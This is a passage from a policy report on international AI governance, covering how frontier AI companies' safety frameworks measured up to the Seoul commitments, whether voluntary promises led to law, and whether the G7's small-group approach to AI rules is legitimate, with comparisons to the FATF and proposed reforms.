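| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful because it shows that better practices are already known. A company could score three times the median using only what its competitors have already written down. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines and need no new science.

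Thresholds were central to the Seoul promise, but all twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so outsiders could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Companies had also committed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control, but most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about decisions such as pausing development. Several frameworks measured risk against what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Most companies had no process for finding kinds of danger they hadn't already listed, and their plans for loss of control mainly described research they hoped to do.

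Few frameworks make clear who could stop a release. Only Anthropic described something close to an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Some caution about these grades is warranted because Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers had helped design the grading criteria. The criteria also require much more than the Seoul text does, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company kept 18 percent of its promise. The grades cover what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

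Some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks and did not clearly justify the change. This matters more than a low first score because the Seoul text allows revisions only with public reasons. Companies present their revisions more favorably. Google DeepMind, for example, titled the announcement of its 2025 update "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework" (cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Unless a company publishes a list of changes, readers have to compare the old and new versions line by line to find out which description is right.

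### Did the summits cause any of this?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks before the Seoul promise, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on them. The summit extended this practice by getting other companies to promise the same by a fixed date.

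The other nine companies published after Seoul, which is better evidence of an effect. They include Naver, G42 and Cohere, which attract less scrutiny than OpenAI and might not have written such a document so soon without the promise. Competition and the approaching EU rules may also have led them to publish. The promise also prompted work inside government. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, written by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson and published by Britain's AI Security Institute, starts from the Seoul promise and summarises current thinking on how to write an effective framework.

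A summit's effect is easiest to show when leaders give an instruction. At Kananaskis, G7 leaders told ministers to deliver a plan on AI and energy by the end of 2025, and the energy ministers agreed one on 31 October. Ministers meeting in Montreal that December wrote that their blueprint for small firms was "responding to commitments" in the leaders' statement (G7). Both promises were kept on time, but the results were more documents. Kirton counts 21 new commitments in the energy plan alone, which may or may not be carried out.

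The network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the leaders' statement in Seoul, is a stronger case because it has led to practical work. Around its launch in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes took part in what Rudolph and MacKellar call the first multinational AI safety testing exercise. Those governments might have cooperated in pairs anyway, but the summit gave them a common project and a date. The best example in law is still the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU copied into its AI Act.

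A change of government can undo such work quickly. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that AI developers report every quarter on their safety tests and training plans. Four months later the new administration repealed the executive order behind that policy, and in April 2025 it replaced the previous rules on how federal agencies manage AI risks. The Bletchley and Seoul summits had not required the United States to adopt these measures, so it broke no explicit promise. But the United States had used them to pursue the summits' general aims, and nothing in the summit texts made them harder to drop.

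### Do voluntary promises lead to law or replace it?

When the companies signed in Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that their commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", according to *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the commitments but said formal regulation would have to back them up.

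California has since done roughly what Hendrycks predicted. Its law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. In both places, lawmakers could use a type of document that companies already knew how to write. They might have borrowed the idea from the three earliest frameworks even without the Seoul summit, but by the time they acted, a dozen companies had shown that publishing one was feasible.

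Britain is the best documented case on the other side. Its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, co-hosted the Seoul meeting and said that the companies' agreements would "continue to pay dividends". She also repeated that it was too early to legislate on AI safety. "We need to get a better handle on the risks," she said, and offered up to 8.5 million pounds for research. Signed promises make it easier for a government to put off a law, but Donelan's stated reason was a lack of knowledge, and she didn't claim that the promises made a law unnecessary. Her government had already said it was too early to legislate before the companies signed, so the promises may have made the delay easier without causing it.

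The legislatures seem to explain the difference between these cases. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any AI summit, and wanted detailed rules to put into practice. The British government did not want a law yet. Voluntary promises probably have little influence on whether a government regulates, but more on what it requires once it decides to.

Company frameworks can also carry their weaknesses into the law. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording loose. A commitment that says the company "may consider" a step is very hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. The EU deals with this better by setting minimum contents for the frameworks, so a company can't escape a duty by leaving it out.

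## Can a small group with invited guests make legitimate and effective AI rules?

The G7 can write effective rules for the AI companies its members regulate, provided those members agree, but they have rarely agreed on frontier models since 2025. Its claim to write rules for anyone else is weaker. Inviting guests does little to strengthen that claim, because it is hard to find a sentence in any G7 text on AI that a guest proposed.

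### The case for a small group

Scholars call cooperation among a few chosen states "minilateralism". Natorski distinguishes it from multilateralism, which is inclusive and rests on general principles. For AI, the argument for a small group runs as follows:

1. AI models change within months, and a few governments can agree faster than many.
2. The G7 governments have legal authority over most of the leading developers outside China.
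3. Governments that did not write the rules can join later.
4. So the G7 should write the first rules and invite others to adopt them.

The claim that small groups make rules quickly is only partly true, because their speed depends on whether their members want similar things. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code in five months. But after the American access order of June 2026, the same governments took four months to produce just a list of options on frontier AI.

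G7 members do have legal authority over AI companies, but most of it belongs to the United States. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any international effort, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it could. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. The G7 is therefore useful for making AI rules mainly because of the United States, which has the least reason to use it for that purpose.

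Other countries can go ahead without the United States. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026, twenty countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the UN while the United States was rejecting regulation. But such a coalition lacks most of the legal authority that justified having a small group.

There is some precedent for small groups setting norms that others join later. Chesterman discusses the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's account of military technology, in which like-minded groups settle norms that later become a basis for wider cooperation. This takes time and makes the system more fragmented. There are small signs of this pattern in the Hiroshima process. Companies that made voluntary pledges at the New Delhi summit are expected to report on them through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, according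 to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026).

### The case against

The opposing argument also has several steps:

1. People should have a say in rules for a technology that affects them.
2. Most people live in countries that have no vote in the G7.
3. Governments tend to write rules that suit their own interests.
4. Rules made without China and most other countries leave gaps.
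5. So the G7's rules lack legitimacy and won't work well either.

The United Nations warned in a press release that the effects of AI risk "being imposed on most people without their having any say". Taken literally, this objection would also apply to every national AI law. California's rules for frontier developers affect users in Lagos, but hardly anyone thinks Nigerians should vote on them. The G7 is more open to the objection than California because it calls its principles "international", addresses them to organisations everywhere and asks other governments to support them.

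There is some evidence that countries outside the G7 would have written different rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which sorts risks into four groups. One group covers environmental risks, including electronic waste and data centres' water use, and another covers unemployment and unequal access to AI. The Hiroshima code's seven risks include none of these, and the G7 dropped the word "environmental" from the code's passage on research between the September and October drafts of 2023. The comparison is imperfect, since the code is for developers of advanced models and the strategy is for a whole continent, but African negotiators would probably have tried to keep the word "environmental".

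Developing countries have different interests. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) classify the Pacific and Caribbean island states as a separate type. India has AI developers and wants more computing power, while Tuvalu has to deal with systems that others build, so inviting India does not give Tuvalu a say.

The point about gaps is the hardest for the G7 to answer. Chinese developers publish powerful models that anyone can download, and G7 rules on testing before release don't apply to them in China. But including China would not close this gap by itself. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

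### Consent, representation and results

Arguments about whether the G7's rules are legitimate often mix up different grounds for legitimacy. One is consent, where a government agreed to a rule and was free to refuse. Another is representation, where someone who speaks for the people affected helped to write the rule. People can also accept a rule for its results, if it makes people safer or better off regardless of who wrote it.

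| Form of outreach | Consent | Representation | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest at one session | None | A brief voice for a country the host chose | Unlikely |
| Partner country for a year | Only if it endorses a text | A voice while officials are still drafting | Possible, if its proposals succeed |
| Endorsing a finished text | Yes, to the whole text | None | Depends on the text |
| Friends Group | Yes, in general terms | A voice in joint projects, but not in the code | Training and workshops |
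| GPAI | Yes, with the power to refuse | An equal say for members | Data and policy tools |
| Practical help, such as the AI Hub | To the help, but not to any rules | A say for some partners in the design | Computing time and advice |

GPAI offers the most, but it doesn't write rules for AI developers. The governments that signed the other texts did consent to them, but their consent means little because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a non-binding text.

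Representation also depends on whom a government speaks for. Egypt's presence at Evian gave Egyptians a voice only to the extent that their government listens to them. Narayanan and Danish write in a brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, that gig workers and the people who label training data deal with AI systems regularly but have no influence on how AI changes their jobs. Inviting more governments would not necessarily help these workers.

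The G7's best claim to legitimacy rests on the results of its rules. If a Californian company fixes a dangerous model because of a G7 rule, a bank customer in Nairobi benefits without having voted for the rule. To make this claim convincingly, the G7 would need evidence that developers test more carefully because of its code, and the Hiroshima reports don't provide it.

### Who takes part?

The most widely quoted figures come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report counted how many of seven initiatives outside the UN each country had endorsed or, for the Council of Europe's convention, helped to draft. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the convention's drafting group, a GPAI declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. A country did not count as a party merely because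 it belonged to the EU or the African Union.

| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 61% |

Only the G7 countries were party to all seven texts, partly because one of the seven was a G7 statement that no other country could join. Without it, nine countries would have been party to every text. The number of countries party to none would still be 118, because every G7 country was also party to other texts.

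The advisory body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. Every UN member took part in adopting the resolutions, so counting them would have reduced the 118 to zero. The advisory body wanted to show exclusion from selective groups, and the number measures that. It doesn't mean that 118 countries had no part in any international text on AI. All parties also count equally, so Nigeria, which signed at Bletchley, counts the same as Britain, which hosted the summit.

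Participation has grown since 2024, when 75 countries were counted as party to at least one text. Eighty-nine countries have endorsed the New Delhi declaration of 2026, so at least 14 of them must be newcomers. Twelve African countries signed it, twice as many as had been party to any of the seven earlier texts. South Centre reports 92 signatories by March 2026, but probably counts the EU and a UN agency as countries. Sixty-nine countries also belong to the Friends Group. These increases are all in endorsements, the easiest kind of participation to expand.

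Okolo and Raji look at conventions, standards bodies and high-level meetings. They define the "Global Majority" as countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose communities others have treated as ethnic minorities. They list examples rather than calculate a participation rate, so their chapter can't show a trend. They name four of these countries as OECD members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) and five others, including Brazil and Egypt, that had adopted the OECD's AI principles. None had signed the Council of Europe's convention by July 2025.

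Technical standards bodies are formally more open. In 2024, the main international committee for AI standards had 39 participating and 26 observing members, had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Its members are national standards organisations, most of which lack deep expertise in AI, so a small country can join and still have nobody able to debate how to test a model.

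### What have outsiders obtained?

*Évian 2026* (2026), from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, takes the most favourable view of the G7's outreach. It reports that France included partner countries in the sherpas' preparations and that they made substantive contributions on digital governance, minerals and development finance, but it gives no example of a partner proposing and obtaining wording, money or an agenda item on AI. It adds an Indian company, Sarvam AI, to the list of those at the leaders' lunch, so India may have had a company there as well as its prime minister.

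Outsiders have got further where they were hosts or full members:

| Request | Standing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's finance minister asks for AI training for developing countries, May 2026 | Guest of the G7 | The digital ministers announced no new training ten days later |
| India seeks better AI in more languages | Host of the New Delhi summit | Companies made a voluntary pledge to improve such testing |
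| Developing countries ask for attention to infrastructure, connectivity and skills, January 2026 | Members of the UN | The chairs made "bridging AI divides" one of four proposed themes for the UN dialogue |
| Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay help to draft the Council of Europe's convention | Participants in the talks | None had signed by July 2025 |

The UN request came from the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that negotiates alongside China. The group probably didn't have to persuade anyone, because the General Assembly had already included help with skills in the dialogue's mandate. The Latin American case is ambiguous too. A government may fail to sign because it dislikes a text or because its legal review is slow, and the five countries may have obtained wording without wanting to be bound by it.

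Funding has been harder to obtain than agreed wording. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for computing, data and skills in developing countries. Three months later, South Centre still described the fund as a proposal.

Countries have also refused to endorse texts, as Brazil and India did with the Evian growth statement. Refusing keeps a country from being associated with a text it dislikes, but gives it little bargaining power, because the G7 can publish the text anyway.

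South Centre told the UN in April, in its *SC Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), that most countries of the Global South feel the effects of AI but remain "largely unable to influence" how the technology develops. Okolo and Raji want these countries to help originate agreements. They reject inviting them to the sidelines of meetings or asking them to sign a text after others have drafted it.

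Some countries outside these summits have started their own. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI, according to Okolo and Raji. It came with a proposed $60 billion fund. African governments agreed on priorities without a G7 host choosing who attended, but they would still need to raise the money.

### How standards against money laundering spread

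The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a useful precedent because it began with a small group and its standards now reach almost every country. The G7 created it at its 1989 Paris summit to stop criminals from passing drug money through banks. It had 16 members at first, and in 1990 it issued forty non-binding recommendations. Its secretariat is at the OECD, which also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework.

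The FATF sends teams of officials to review how countries apply its standards and publishes the names of those that fall short. In June 2000 it listed 15 countries and territories, none of them members, including the Bahamas, Nauru, the Philippines and Russia. Banks treat customers in listed countries as risky, which makes payments slower and more expensive. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being on the FATF's "grey list" reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average.

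The FATF also admitted new members, including Brazil in 2000, China in 2007 and India in 2010. It now has about forty members, and regional bodies apply its standards in more than 200 countries and territories. So a small group's rules can spread, and some outsiders can come to help write them. But the early joiners had little choice, so it is hard to call their consent free.

The results are also disappointing. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize probably about 0.2 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Some banks have found it too expensive to check charities and money-transfer companies that serve poor countries, and have closed their accounts.

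The comparison with AI holds in one important way, since the United States controls access to many of the most capable models, much as the FATF's founders controlled access to the major banking centres. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the FATF as one example of how an organisation might harmonise AI rules. It says future regulations might limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance, and suggests that help with implementation would let more countries qualify. The "trusted partners" idea that leaders discussed at Evian would use access in a similar way.

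The comparison with the FATF fails in other ways. Every country has banks that criminals can use to move money, so every government has something to regulate, but only a few countries have frontier AI developers. If Ghana adopted the Hiroshima code in full, hardly anything would change in California, where a dangerous model is more likely to originate. The G7 would have to put pressure on its own members, whereas the FATF's early list named only non-members.

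A country that loses access to dollar payments has no good substitute, but one that loses access to American models can download Chinese ones. FATF reviewers can also check compliance by reading a country's laws and counting its prosecutions, but governments have no agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe enough, and an inspector would need access that companies and China are reluctant to give.

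#### Carney's comparison

At Evian, Carney compared Altman's proposed forum for AI standards with the Financial Stability Board, according to Hemmadi. The board also grew out of a G7 project, a forum of finance officials started in 1999. The G20 expanded that forum into the board, which included China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The board also consults about 70 other countries and territories through six regional groups.

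Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the country's proposed technology stability board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, doesn't approve banks' products. Solomon had discussed AI safety with G7 and other G20 governments, but a board with the same members as the Financial Stability Board would have to include China. He was still calling for the new board on 3 December, Karadeglija reports.

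### Four reforms

The easiest reform would be for hosts to publish their criteria for invitations. For instance, France could have explained why it invited Egypt and not Nigeria. A host could still write criteria to fit a list it had already chosen, and some diplomatic reasons are awkward to publish. But published criteria would let excluded countries object. This would make representation fairer, though it would not give any guest more influence.

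Countries outside the group would gain more from helping to draft the rules than from attending as guests. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes open consultation in which a diverse range of countries help to set the agenda, make rules and write standards. It takes the UN climate convention and the World Trade Organization as models, though both also show how slow this approach can be. The trade negotiations that began in Doha in 2001 never produced the full agreement WTO members wanted.

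The G7 could adopt a weaker version without giving anyone a veto. Before the next revision of the Hiroshima code, it could send a draft to the Friends Group, allow two months for comments, and publish each comment with a reply. In 2023 the public had one week to comment. This process would also finally produce evidence of whether outsiders change anything. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* proposes a different way to widen participation, which is to include governments and civil society in the standards process that AI executives offered at Evian. It also calls for the results to be enforceable. This matters to countries outside the group because they can't enforce anything against an American developer themselves.

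Paying for countries to take part addresses a more basic problem. South Centre asks organisers to set aside money and technical help so that developing countries can participate, and it told the UN dialogue in July that commitments need "financing & measurable progress" (South Centre (2026)). Travel costs are small. Switzerland expects the main event of its 2027 summit to cost about 6 million francs, and a tenth of that would pay for 120 delegates at 5,000 francs each. But money for travel isn't enough. GPAI's lower fee has not attracted another African country. Okolo and Raji therefore also recommend fellowships, local research centres and training for officials, so that delegates have something specific to propose. They expect governments in the Global Majority to pay for part of this.

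A formal link to the UN dialogue would give every country a chance to question the G7's work. A G7 host could present its draft texts there and report the reactions to the sherpas. The UN advisory body originally recommended that the dialogue meet twice a year instead of once, and that governments voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) makes the more ambitious suggestion that the dialogue work towards a global roadmap. Governments would first have to widen the dialogue's mandate, perhaps when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

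The obstacle is political. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, so it is unlikely to submit G7 drafts to a UN meeting. Some delegates may also have trouble getting visas for the dialogue's second session, which will be in New York. South Centre wants later sessions to take place in developing countries. In the meantime, without needing the G7 host's permission, Japan could present the Hiroshima reports to the dialogue itself, and Switzerland could invite the dialogue's chairs to help prepare the Geneva summit.
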